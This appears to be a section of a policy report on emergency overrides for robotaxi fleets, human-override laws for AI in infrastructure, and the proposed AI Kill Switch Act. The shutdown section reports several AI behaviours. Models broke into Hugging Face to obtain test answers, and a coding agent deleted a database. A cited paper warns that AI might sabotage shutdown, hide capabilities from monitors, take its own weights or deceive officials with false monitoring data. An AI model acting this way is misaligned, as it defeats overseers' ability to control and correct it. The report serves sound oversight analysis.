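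The number of stalled cars is uncertain. Local News Matters puts it at over 1,500, which may include cars that Waymo directed to pull over. When the state's utilities commission questioned Waymo at a conference in January, the company's representative conceded only that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances" (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026).

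### Why a whole fleet asked for help at once

A company can get by with few remote staff as long as its cars need help at different times, but this arrangement fails quickly when many need help at once. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 cars and ten remote staff, who can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every five hours, so the staff receive 200 requests an hour and are idle two-thirds of the time.

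In a power cut, each moving car sends two requests an hour to the staff. At first all 1,000 cars are moving, so they send 2,000 requests an hour, more than three times the 600 the staff can handle. The queue grows until about 700 cars are standing still, because waiting cars make no new requests and the 300 still moving make only 600 an hour. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 70 minutes, and so does the fire service if the same staff answer all calls in the order they arrive.

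The company could have 34 staff ready instead of ten, or it could make the cars request confirmation less often. Waymo mainly chose the second option. It said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution when its fleet was small, and was now giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the example, requests would have to fall by 70% to eliminate the queue. This reduces human checking on a night when the streets are unusually chaotic, so it is an improvement only if the software can handle those junctions alone.

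Waymo also told the city in March 2026 that it could increase its remote staff as demand rose. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Mahmood objected to relying on staff in the Philippines. The number of staff seems to matter more than their location. An earthquake in San Francisco won't hit an office abroad, though staff there still need a working connection to the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and warns that hundreds of frozen cars could get in the way after a natural disaster.

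Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem was operational management rather than the cars' software. He also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators should now demand some proof that the companies can handle an earthquake. The queue for help supports this, because a car that passes every test on its own can still stall if a thousand others need help at once. A regulator would therefore have to test the fleet and its staff together.

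### What officials may now order

Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* reproduces the part of AB 1777 that deals with emergencies. It gives officials three ways to intervene.

- An official can send the company an "emergency geofencing message", which tells its cars to leave or avoid an area.
- An official can speak to the company's remote staff, either on a dedicated phone line or through a voice link in the car. The staff must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilise the car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it.
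- If a car has manual controls that let someone on the spot move it, the company must give police and firefighters access to them in an emergency and train them to use them.

The law exempts trucks of 10,001 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) or more from having to offer the voice link or the manual controls, but not from its geofencing requirement.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits to the companies, wrote the detailed rules. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced their adoption on 28 April 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) confirms that the emergency provisions took effect on 1 July.

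The 30-second rule already existed at the time of the 53-minute wait but had not yet taken effect. The law requires a dedicated phone line for officials but still doesn't require dedicated staff to answer it. A company that uses the same staff for officials' calls and cars' requests could therefore comply on ordinary days but fail in the next power cut. Having a few people take only officials' calls would fix this cheaply.

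### One order from start to finish

Well before any emergency, a fire department notifies a company that it wants to send geofencing messages. The company then has 30 business days to provide everything the department needs to send them.

Some months later, a gas main breaks. A fire dispatcher messages the company, telling it which street its cars must avoid and for how long, say two hours. Police officers and other first responders could send the message too. The law's list of officials "includes, but is not limited to" these groups, so it isn't clear exactly who holds this power. The sender can use any "commonly available" means of communication and identify the place by an address, a junction or coordinates.

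The company now has to decide whether the message is real. Neither the law nor the DMV's geofencing provisions require the sender to prove their identity or the company to check it. Companies can use the 30 days of preparation to agree on a login or password with each department, and sensible ones probably do, but the published rules don't require it.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to certify that its cars meet industry standards for defending against "false vehicle control commands". This protects the link between the company and the car, but an impostor could still deceive the company into sending a genuine command, which those defenses would not block.

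Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The law sets no deadline for the cars to leave. A car travelling at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in two minutes, so a car a kilometre from the gas leak may reach it before the instruction arrives. A car that has lost its mobile connection won't receive the instruction, and one waiting for permission to cross a junction where the traffic lights are out may be unable to leave until it gets that permission.

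The order lasts for the period the dispatcher gave, and an official can extend it. The law has no provision for ending it early. It also has no limit on the order's size or length, though the period should be based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency. An impostor could therefore send an order covering a whole city for a week. A company can limit the damage by obeying small orders at once and phoning the department back about very large ones, much as an electricity network can hold an unusual number of disconnection commands. The company would have to finish the call within two minutes or risk breaking the law.

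If a company's cars don't follow an order, the DMV can restrict or suspend the company's permit. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

The official record is patchy. Companies with commercial fleets must send the DMV quarterly reports on immobilised cars, stating when, where and for how long each car was stuck, who or what moved it, and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle. They don't have to report the geofencing orders, so outsiders can't tell how many orders officials sent, how quickly companies obeyed them, or how many were false. A monthly list of orders, with the sender's department and the time the company passed each one on, would be far shorter than the hospital logs that nobody could read.

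### A false responder at the roadside

Someone standing next to a car can also pretend to be a responder, and the public rules offer little protection against this either. The remote staff must be able to let an emergency official move the car, but the law doesn't specify how they should recognise one. An officer who stops a driverless car for a traffic violation has to state a name and department, both of which an impostor could easily invent.

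Keeping the instructions for stopping a driverless car secret can't do much to keep out impostors. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each company to publish a plan that explains to first responders how to contact its staff, immobilise a car and get it off the road. Publishing the plan is sensible because a firefighter from the next county may need it. The instructions would not stay secret anyway, since Waymo alone had trained more than 25,000 responders by the end of 2025.

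The danger depends on how much control the impostor gets and whether anyone is in the car. Stopping an empty taxi is a nuisance, but taking control of one with a passenger inside could be an abduction, and there is no driver to refuse. Remote staff may see the scene through the car's cameras, so an impostor would need a convincing uniform and would probably appear on video. This deters some people but doesn't verify that someone is an official.

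A company could require more proof for more dangerous requests. Staff could stop a car for anyone who claims to be a responder, since the passenger can then get out. Before handing over a car with someone inside, staff could phone the dispatch centre, which knows where its crews are. The dispatch centre may not answer on a night like 20 December, so staff also need permission to hand over an empty car without calling.

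The published plans must also explain how responders can use the manual controls without speaking to anyone. In that case, an interlock that holds the car to walking pace under emergency manual control would protect better than an identity check. A firefighter could still move the car out of the lane, but a thief or kidnapper would have little use for it.

### Who should have to move a stalled car

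At the March hearing, San Francisco officials said that removing stalled cars was not the city's responsibility and that first responders should concentrate on emergencies. Waymo agreed that it relied on first responders too much. The manual controls, which let first responders move a car, could increase that reliance, because a company has less reason to pay its own staff to fetch a car if a fire crew will move it for free. The new quarterly reports record when a first responder drove a car away, so the DMV will at least be able to see whether this becomes more common.

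Several proposals would fine the companies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill SB 1246 would set civil penalties of $1,000 to $10,000 for obstructing vehicles and require reports on the companies' remote staff and local technicians. In July 2026, a San Francisco supervisor called for fines on companies whose cars interfere with emergency operations, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

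On 4 July, three days after the emergency powers took effect, Waymo cars stalled again in San Francisco and added to gridlock around the holiday celebrations. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, then warned robotaxi companies to stop blocking first responders and wanted changes by the end of the month, as Newsradio 600 KOGO's *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (2026) reports. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for tighter standards during major events as well as emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Kevin Mullin, a congressman from the area, introduced a bill for nationwide standards.

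Lurie's request points to a gap in AB 1777. The law defines an emergency as a "sudden, unexpected occurrence", and a holiday with a fixed date does not easily fit that definition. For Fleet Week in October, the city's transport officials instead set restrictions in advance, including a ban on Waymo pickups and drop-offs in parts of the waterfront (Barmann 2026, *Tuesday Morning Topline*). Where possible, planning ahead is safer than issuing an emergency order because there is time to check who is asking.

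### Ordering the company or commanding its cars

California mostly gives officials power over the company, which commands the cars. Officials can operate a car directly only through its manual controls, one car at a time. The state could have let officials send commands straight to the cars.

| Power | Speed | Reach | What an impostor could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geofencing order to the company | Company must pass it on within 2 minutes | Whole fleet | Keeping cars out of an area |
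| Voice request to remote staff | Staff must answer within 30 seconds | Usually one car | Stopping or moving it, if the staff believe them |
| Manual controls | As long as it takes to reach the car | One car | Moving or immobilising it |
| Direct command (not in California's rules) | Possibly seconds | Up to the whole fleet | Whatever the command allows |

A direct command would save perhaps two minutes on a normal day. On 20 December it could have saved an hour, because officials wouldn't have had to wait for Waymo's overloaded staff to answer. It would also work when a company was reluctant to take its taxis off the road on a busy evening.

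Letting responders command cars directly would create a much larger attack surface. If 20,000 responders each held a credential, and each credential had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a year, thieves would get about 20 a year. Under the present system, a thief with a dispatcher's login still has to go through the company, where staff may question a fire service request to remove every car from the city. Direct commands would also need equipment in every car, which could conflict with federal law. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, suggests that federal vehicle rules may preempt some of California's equipment requirements, such as the voice link.

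But the company is also a single point of failure, and moving the cars with their manual controls is slow. If a responder needs three minutes to move each car, clearing 1,500 of them takes 75 hours of work, on a night when firefighters are needed elsewhere.

For this reason, a limited direct command might be worth adding. A fire engine could send nearby cars a signed request, like the certificate-based ones that some traffic signals accept, and the cars could respond only by pulling over or clearing a lane. Someone who stole a fire engine's certificate could then empty only one street at a time, and couldn't direct a car to take its passenger anywhere. The request would have to work without remote confirmation, or the cars would have to queue for it again.

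## Laws that require operators to keep human override of AI

California's emergency rules for driverless cars give outside officials power over a company's fleet. Other laws and bills require operators to ensure that their own staff can supervise an AI or take control from it.

Suppose an AI balances a city's power network. Every four seconds it adjusts batteries, small generators and the demand of large customers who have agreed to vary their use. This goes well beyond the forecasting that ERCOT used AI for in Texas. One evening the AI starts draining the batteries two hours before demand peaks, and an engineer wants to stop it. Her legal position depends a great deal on where the city is.

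### California's SB 833

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 833 in February 2025 to put "a human in the loop", according to his office's *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*. The first version only stated an intention to ban AI from making or carrying out plans for critical infrastructure without human oversight.

The March version, shown beside the first in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB833 Compare Versions* (2025), added a duty for state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to monitor their AI in real time and to have a person approve any plan or action before the AI carried it out. It exempted existing automated systems if human oversight would cause a pause that destabilised them. The Senate passed this version 37–0 in June.

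An amendment in early July added a duty to report harmful incidents involving AI, within four hours if the public was still in urgent danger. The penalty was up to $500 for each week a report was late. McNerney soon agreed to remove the reporting rules because of concerns including possible conflicts with other bills, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025). TechNet, a technology industry group, had objected that the state might not be able to protect confidential information in the reports from attackers.

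The final text of *SB 833*, dated 17 July 2025, gave agencies until 1 July 2026 to comply (CalMatters, 2025). It required each agency to put at least one trained employee in charge of oversight, assess its AI every year and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology. It contained no penalty.

The final text also changed the exception. If an agency's oversight staff found that prior approval was "substantially disruptive" to the AI's operation, the agency had to review the AI's actions periodically instead. This exception covered both new and existing systems, but it removed only the need for prior approval, while the March exemption had also removed real-time monitoring. The bill didn't define "periodically". If the bill had applied to the city's network, a monthly review would have covered about 650,000 adjustments.

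Oversight would have been expensive because watching one AI around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs. The state's emergency services office expected to need six new staff and $4.6 million in the first year, and legislative staff thought the total for all agencies might reach tens of millions of dollars a year.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee held the bill on 13 August 2026, six weeks after the compliance date in its text, and the bill died when the two-year session ended. Its published history lists no reason, but cost is a plausible one because the committee's job is to weigh costs.

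SB 833 would probably not have helped the engineer even if it had passed, because it covered only state agencies. A city's power network normally belongs to the city or a private company.

The law relies on agencies to identify their own systems, and some might also have failed to notice that it applied to them. When the Department of Technology surveyed state bodies about high-risk automated decision systems, all 198 that replied said they had none. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found this hard to reconcile with the growing use of AI in state infrastructure. The survey covered decisions that affect people's access to things like housing and credit, so it doesn't show how agencies would have answered about infrastructure, but it raises doubts about how reliably they identify their own systems.

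### The shutdown duty that Montana removed

In January 2025, Montana legislators began considering *Senate Bill No. 212* (Montana Legislature, 2025). As introduced, the bill applied to any person, company or organisation using AI to control a critical infrastructure facility. It required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". The operator also had to consider what a full shutdown might disrupt and have a fallback that would keep the facility running without the AI. The operator had to test this plan and review it every year.

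"Reasonable" is vague, but it lets the standard vary with the equipment. An hour might be reasonable for an AI that schedules reservoir pumps, but hardly for one that adjusts a power network every four seconds.

Governor Greg Gianforte signed a very different text on 16 April. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still describes the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure", which the law doesn't do. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), the operator must write a reasonable risk management policy after it starts using the AI, and must consider a recognised framework in doing so, such as the one from the US standards agency NIST. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

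The Act sets no deadline for the policy and no penalty for failing to write one. It doesn't require the policy to include a way of stopping the AI. It also covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which it doesn't define, so it is arguable whether draining a battery counts.

The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. A restriction that infringes on property rights or free expression must be narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest", and the Act gives examples of such interests. In the first draft, which required shutdown capability, one example was ensuring that operators could shut down an AI and return a facility to human control. The enacted version replaces this example with ensuring that operators write a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so a Montana city could still try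 to require an off switch, but the Act makes this slightly harder, and the city couldn't point to explicit support from the legislature.

MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the change as a softening but doesn't attribute it to anyone. The best argument for the change is probably that a policy lets each operator choose safeguards that suit its equipment, and that a badly handled shutdown could cause a blackout. But the first draft already addressed the blackout risk by requiring a tested fallback.

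The softer version seems to be the one spreading. ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for state legislators, uses the enacted wording about a risk management policy. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which a House committee approved during the 2025–26 session, would require such policies for AI-controlled critical infrastructure.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

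The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the deployer is the company that runs the power network. The strictest duties apply only to AI the Act classifies as high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, spot malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

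Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority matters because a stop button is of little use to an engineer at night if she first has to wake a manager. Deployers must also monitor the AI, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

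Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a two-person rule only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For infrastructure, the Act allows one person to stop an AI alone, which is sensible, but it also allows one person to switch it back on.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act. The regulation cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason. It did not change the wording of Articles 14, 15 and 26. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes on the text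 of the Act.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the Act won't cover high-risk AI already in use before that date unless its design changes significantly. Public authorities have to comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers every unit of the same model, so a company that sells one in November 2027 can go on selling identical ones for years. A private network company that wants to avoid the new duties therefore has a reason to keep an old AI and put off major improvements.

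### Whether the Act covers the city's AI

Annex III lists AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. According to McCann FitzGerald, the European Commission's draft guidelines limit this to AI that directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm and is used by an organisation that its government has designated as a critical entity.

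In the draft's electricity examples, a system that looks for anomalies while monitoring grid stability is high-risk, but one that forecasts demand to optimise the grid is not, as long as something else handles the core safety functions. The city's AI falls between these examples because balancing the network involves some of both kinds of work.

The July amendments, which came after the draft, help a little. They exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation or automation, but any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. If a failure of the city's AI could black out a hospital, the AI probably counts, even if the provider sells it as a way to save money.

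If separate protective equipment would prevent the blackout, the legal requirement for human override may not apply to the AI. This encourages operators to keep a simple safety layer outside the AI, which is good engineering. But the engineer may then have no legal right to a stop button, even though an AI that wrongly drains the batteries can do expensive damage that the protective equipment wasn't built to prevent.

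The draft classifies AI that adjusts traffic lights as high-risk, but not AI that only offers insights, as Google's Green Light does. Engineers make roughly the same distinction between controlling and advising.

### What the engineer could rely on

| | SB 833, final text | Montana, first draft | Montana, enacted | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the city's AI? | Only if a state agency runs the network | Yes, if the network is a critical facility | Also depends on "consequential decision" | If it is a safety component and the operator is a critical entity |
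| Who may stop it? | Not stated, though staff can refuse approval | Not stated | Not stated | Trained staff chosen by the operator |
| How fast? | Before each action, unless the exception applies | In a "reasonable" time | Not stated | Not stated |
| Into what fallback mode? | Not stated | Human control, with a tested plan | Not stated | A "safe state" |
| With what proof of identity? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated for the stop button |
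| Penalty | None | None | None | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |

Montana's first draft had the clearest fallback, and the EU Act is the only one of the four with a fine.

For a power network, the Act's "safe state" has to be read as meaning that something else takes over when the AI halts, such as the fixed rules that Google's data centres fall back on. Otherwise, if the AI halts while the batteries are draining, they may keep draining at the last setting it chose. Article 15 mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make an AI robust, but doesn't require them.

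### The objection that people are too slow

If the engineer needs 30 seconds to check an adjustment, seven more will be waiting by the time she approves it. Hiring more engineers would clear the queue, but each check would still take 30 seconds, and a power network can't wait that long for every correction. SB 833's basic rule was therefore unworkable for this kind of AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection defended the exception as necessary flexibility, but the fastest systems would normally have operated under it.

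It would be better for people to approve limits instead of individual actions. Each hour, the engineer could set how far the AI may charge or drain the batteries, and an interlock in the local equipment would enforce those limits. She would make 24 decisions a day instead of 21,600. SB 833 required approval of "any plan or action", so approving only the hourly limits would apparently not have been enough.

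Many of an AI's decisions aren't urgent. In 2025, California's grid operator, CAISO, was preparing to use AI to help manage outages. If such a system proposes taking a line out of service for maintenance next Tuesday, a person has plenty of time to check the proposal.

Article 14 avoids most of the problem because it requires that people be able to step in, but not that they approve everything first. The fastest failures still need an automatic monitor, as in the data-centre example, and none of these texts clearly requires one.

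### The objection that approval is only nominal

A person can also approve every proposal without checking any of them. If the engineer sees 300 proposals a shift and one in 3,000 is dangerous, she meets a dangerous one about every ten shifts, and it may look much like the thousands of harmless ones she has approved. She may start clicking through out of habit, as some of the hospital staff in Oslo did. Nominal approval may even be worse than none, because the operator feels safer and has somebody to blame when things go wrong.

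Defenders of human approval can cite the training in SB 833 and the provision on automation bias in Article 14. Both are worth having, but people who know about the bias will probably still be prone to it when they review the 300th proposal of a shift. Giving them fewer, more important decisions should help more, which is another reason to have them approve hourly limits.

An operator can also test whether an engineer really checks proposals before approving them. It could occasionally include a test proposal that is not connected to the equipment and that an attentive engineer should reject. If she rejects 18 out of 20, her approval is a useful safeguard, but if she rejects only three, the operator should stop relying on it. None of the laws or bills requires such a test.

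The reporting rules that McNerney removed from SB 833 would have required each report to describe how well human oversight had worked in detecting or preventing the incident. Over a few years, these reports might have shown whether people were catching the AI's mistakes or just approving them. But the rules also counted any system failure that required manual intervention to prevent harm as a reportable event, so staff who disliked paperwork might have hesitated to intervene. Longer reporting deadlines for incidents that staff stopped in time would have reduced this problem.

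### Whether any law protects the override itself

None of these texts expressly addresses the risk of an impostor using the override. SB 833 would have kept some records confidential and required agencies to check their AI for vulnerabilities every year, but it didn't specify how an agency would recognise the person giving approval. Its final wording may even have moved away from the issue. The committee's version counted infrastructure as critical if its incapacity, destruction or "unintended use" would do serious harm, and "unintended use" fairly describes what an impostor does. The version printed the next day says "but not unintended use", possibly because of a drafting error.

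Montana's law has no security requirement either. Separate federal rules cover the cybersecurity of the American high-voltage grid, but generally not of a city's local wires.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring that the override be protected from impostors. It requires high-risk AI to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. A false stop command alters an AI's use, so a regulator could reasonably apply the article to the stop button. But the attacks it lists are on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs. The article also offers little protection against misuse by the operator's own staff, because an employee with a valid login isn't an unauthorised third party.

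Some AI systems also come under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. If such a system meets that law's requirements and has the documents to show it, the EU treats it as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection against unauthorised access, for example through authentication, so a manufacturer that builds a stop button into its software would have to control who can use it. That requirement may not cover a switch that the operator's own electricians wired into the control room, because the switch may not be part of the product.

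The Act also doesn't require the button to work without the AI's cooperation. A regulator could argue that a button the AI can disable doesn't allow effective oversight, but an operator buying an AI before December 2027 would do better to put the requirement in the contract.

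## Government power to shut down frontier AI models

An engineer with a stop button can disconnect an AI model from her city's power network, but the model keeps running for its other customers. To stop it everywhere, somebody has to go to the developer. Several American politicians want the government to be able to order this kind of shutdown for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time.

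In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers to a test of their hacking skills, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. Within days, U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, responded by introducing the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917.

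### Which companies the Act covers

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at the prices cloud companies charge. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The Act exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

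Probably only a handful of companies meet both thresholds. Some may not be developers, because the Act also covers a company that builds someone else's model into its own product. If a software company earns $600 million a year from an assistant that runs on a frontier model, both the company and the model's developer could receive an order.

The thresholds may change, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions through CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, within 90 days of the law's passage and every year after that. The Secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, what the models can do, and how developers distribute the models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy.

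An order to shut down a closed-weight model has a good chance of working because the developer keeps the weights. Lieu cited hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" when he called on Congress to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). A developer that has published a model's weights can't shut down copies that other people have downloaded, such as one a criminal group runs on its own computers.

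It is harder to tell whether the Act covers models that a company keeps for its own staff. The Act does not cover a company that sells no access to any frontier model. If a company sells one model and keeps a stronger one in-house, the stronger model's status is ambiguous, because it meets the Act's cost threshold but earns nothing and has no outside users.

### What counts as an incident

The government could order a shutdown only after a "covered incident". The Act lists four:

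- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the model down, or interferes with it.
- The model does something that its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the Act calls a "loss-of-control scenario". Examples include disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions, and getting hold of its own weights.

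Only the second requires a minimum level of harm. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database caused far less than $100 million in damage, but a regulator could argue that it had pursued a goal nobody gave it. The company would then have to report the deletion to the government within 15 days, and the Secretary could issue an order.

A broad definition makes sense for reports, because small failures can be an early sign of bigger ones. But it could also produce more reports than anyone can read. If a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks a day and one in a million goes wrong in this way, the company has 100 incidents a day to report, and CISA would have the same problem as the Norwegian hospitals with their override logs. A broad definition is more worrying for orders, because only the proportionality requirement would then prevent a drastic response to a trivial incident.

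An event isn't a covered incident if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or during other structured testing. Without this exception, companies would have a reason to test less. But the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The Act defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so CISA could argue that the exception ended when the models got out. OpenAI could reply that the whole run was "other structured testing", which the Act doesn't define. A sentence limiting the exception to what stays inside the test environment would settle this.

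Before issuing an order, the Secretary must also determine that an incident "has occurred". A credible risk of one is not enough, although the Secretary must consider such risks when writing rules about what companies must be able to do. The requirement that an incident has occurred makes the Act narrower than its sponsors describe.

The bill's sponsors give a second reason for it besides Hugging Face. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Commerce Department used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June 2026 because they were so capable at hacking. The sponsors consider that law an awkward tool for the job. They say the bill addresses this problem too, but it doesn't count a dangerous capability as a covered incident unless the model conceals it or uses it in a way nobody intended.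 As written, the bill would not have authorised the June shutdown, and an administration in the same position would probably use the export law again. It would then not be bound by the bill's requirements to report to Congress and keep the response proportionate.

### From the order to the appeal

If a model that thousands of companies use starts removing its own safety restrictions, the Secretary, acting through CISA's director, consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Act doesn't require either of them to agree, so this is not a two-person rule. Even if it did, the three officials would not be very independent of each other, because the same president appoints them all.

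The Secretary can then order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut it down completely. In writing the rules, CISA must also consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the model, giving it less computing power or disabling one of its capabilities. If the model removes its restrictions only when it can run programs, disabling that ability might be enough.

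After receiving the order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the data that its systems record automatically. This keeps the evidence and lets the company restart the model if the order turns out to be a mistake. The company must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried out the order. CISA must then check this itself, for example by inspecting the site or examining the telemetry.

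| Step | Time limit in the Act |
|---|---|
| Company reports an incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| Company preserves the evidence, notifies users and confirms | "As soon as practicable" |
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| Secretary decides | 5 days after the request; silence counts as refusal |
| Company goes to the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order |
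| Secretary reports to Congress | None |
| Order ends | None |

Asking the Secretary to reconsider does not suspend the order. This is necessary because otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running for a week by filing a request. But it makes a wrong order expensive. A company that earns $50 billion a year from a model would lose nearly $700 million in the five days it waits for an answer from the same official who gave the order. The Act doesn't stop the court from suspending an order while it considers the case, so a company with a strong argument would probably go to court immediately.

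The audit and the report to Congress provide a better record than California requires for its orders to driverless fleets. But the public might see little of it, because the Act exempts the nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom of information laws.

The Act allows fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order and up to $2 million a day for breaking its other rules. For a company just over the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times what it earns from the system in a day. For the $50 billion company, it is about 15% of a day's earnings, so disobeying could be cheaper than complying until a court rules. CISA also has to give notice and offer a hearing before fining a company. The Attorney General can separately ask a federal court to step in, which is probably a stronger threat to the largest companies than the fines.

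### What happens to the model's users

A hospital may use a frontier model to summarise patients' records, and a power company may use the same model to plan repairs. If a government ordered that model shut down, both would lose access to it, even though the order was not addressed to them.

The Act mentions this danger twice, both times in the list of things CISA must consider when it writes its rules. CISA must consider the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, and the possibility of moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. Neither limits the order itself. An order must be proportionate to the incident, but the Act doesn't require the Secretary to weigh how the shutdown would affect a hospital.

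A requirement to prepare backups would help the government as well as users. Suppose that stopping a model for a day costs its users $200 million, and that a real loss of control would cost $10 billion (both figures are invented). If a day's stop would prevent the loss, it is worth ordering whenever the chance that the danger is real exceeds 2%. If the developer can move most users to an earlier version, and the stop costs only $20 million, the threshold falls to 0.2%. The Secretary can then act on weaker evidence, and therefore earlier, which matters a good deal when the model may be hiding what it does.

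An earlier version of the model is the easiest backup because the developer runs it and can redirect requests to it without the users doing anything. It is useless if it has the same fault, or if an intruder has taken over the computers that both versions run on. A backup outside the developer's control, such as another company's model or the hospital's old procedures, protects against more kinds of failure, but only the hospital can prepare it. The laws on operators' duties mostly don't require the hospital to do so.

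The duty to notify users gives them limited protection because the Act doesn't require the notice to arrive before the model stops. If 1,000 customers use the model for urgent work, 20 employees phoning them at five minutes a call would need more than four hours to reach them all. An automatic message would be faster, but it could still arrive after the shutdown. In many incidents, it would be safe to suspend the suspicious accounts first and give everyone else an hour's warning. The power to suspend particular accounts and patterns of use would allow this, if the company can tell which ones are involved.

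### How a company would recognise a genuine order

The Act doesn't specify how a company should authenticate an order. It doesn't require the order to be in writing or name the officials who may deliver it. CISA could address this when it writes its rules, or in the voluntary shutdown standards it would have to publish within 180 days.

This gap is easier to close than the similar one in California's driverless car law. A driverless car company may hear from any of hundreds of fire and police departments and has two minutes to act. A frontier developer would hear from one Secretary, perhaps once in several years, and would have to act "as soon as practicable", which leaves time for a phone call. The Secretary's office and a handful of companies could exchange names and numbers in an afternoon, and each company could then verify an order by calling a number it already had. The main danger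 is that nobody does this until the first order arrives, when a company facing penalties of $20 million a day may be reluctant to question it.

The AI itself is a less familiar threat to a shutdown order. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, warns that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. It might also give its users false monitoring data to hide a problem, or compromise the computers that would carry the order. If a company's staff use the model to handle their email, the government should therefore not send the order by email. A separate channel is better, such as a phone call to a named person, followed by a visit from an official if there is any doubt.

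### The rival bills

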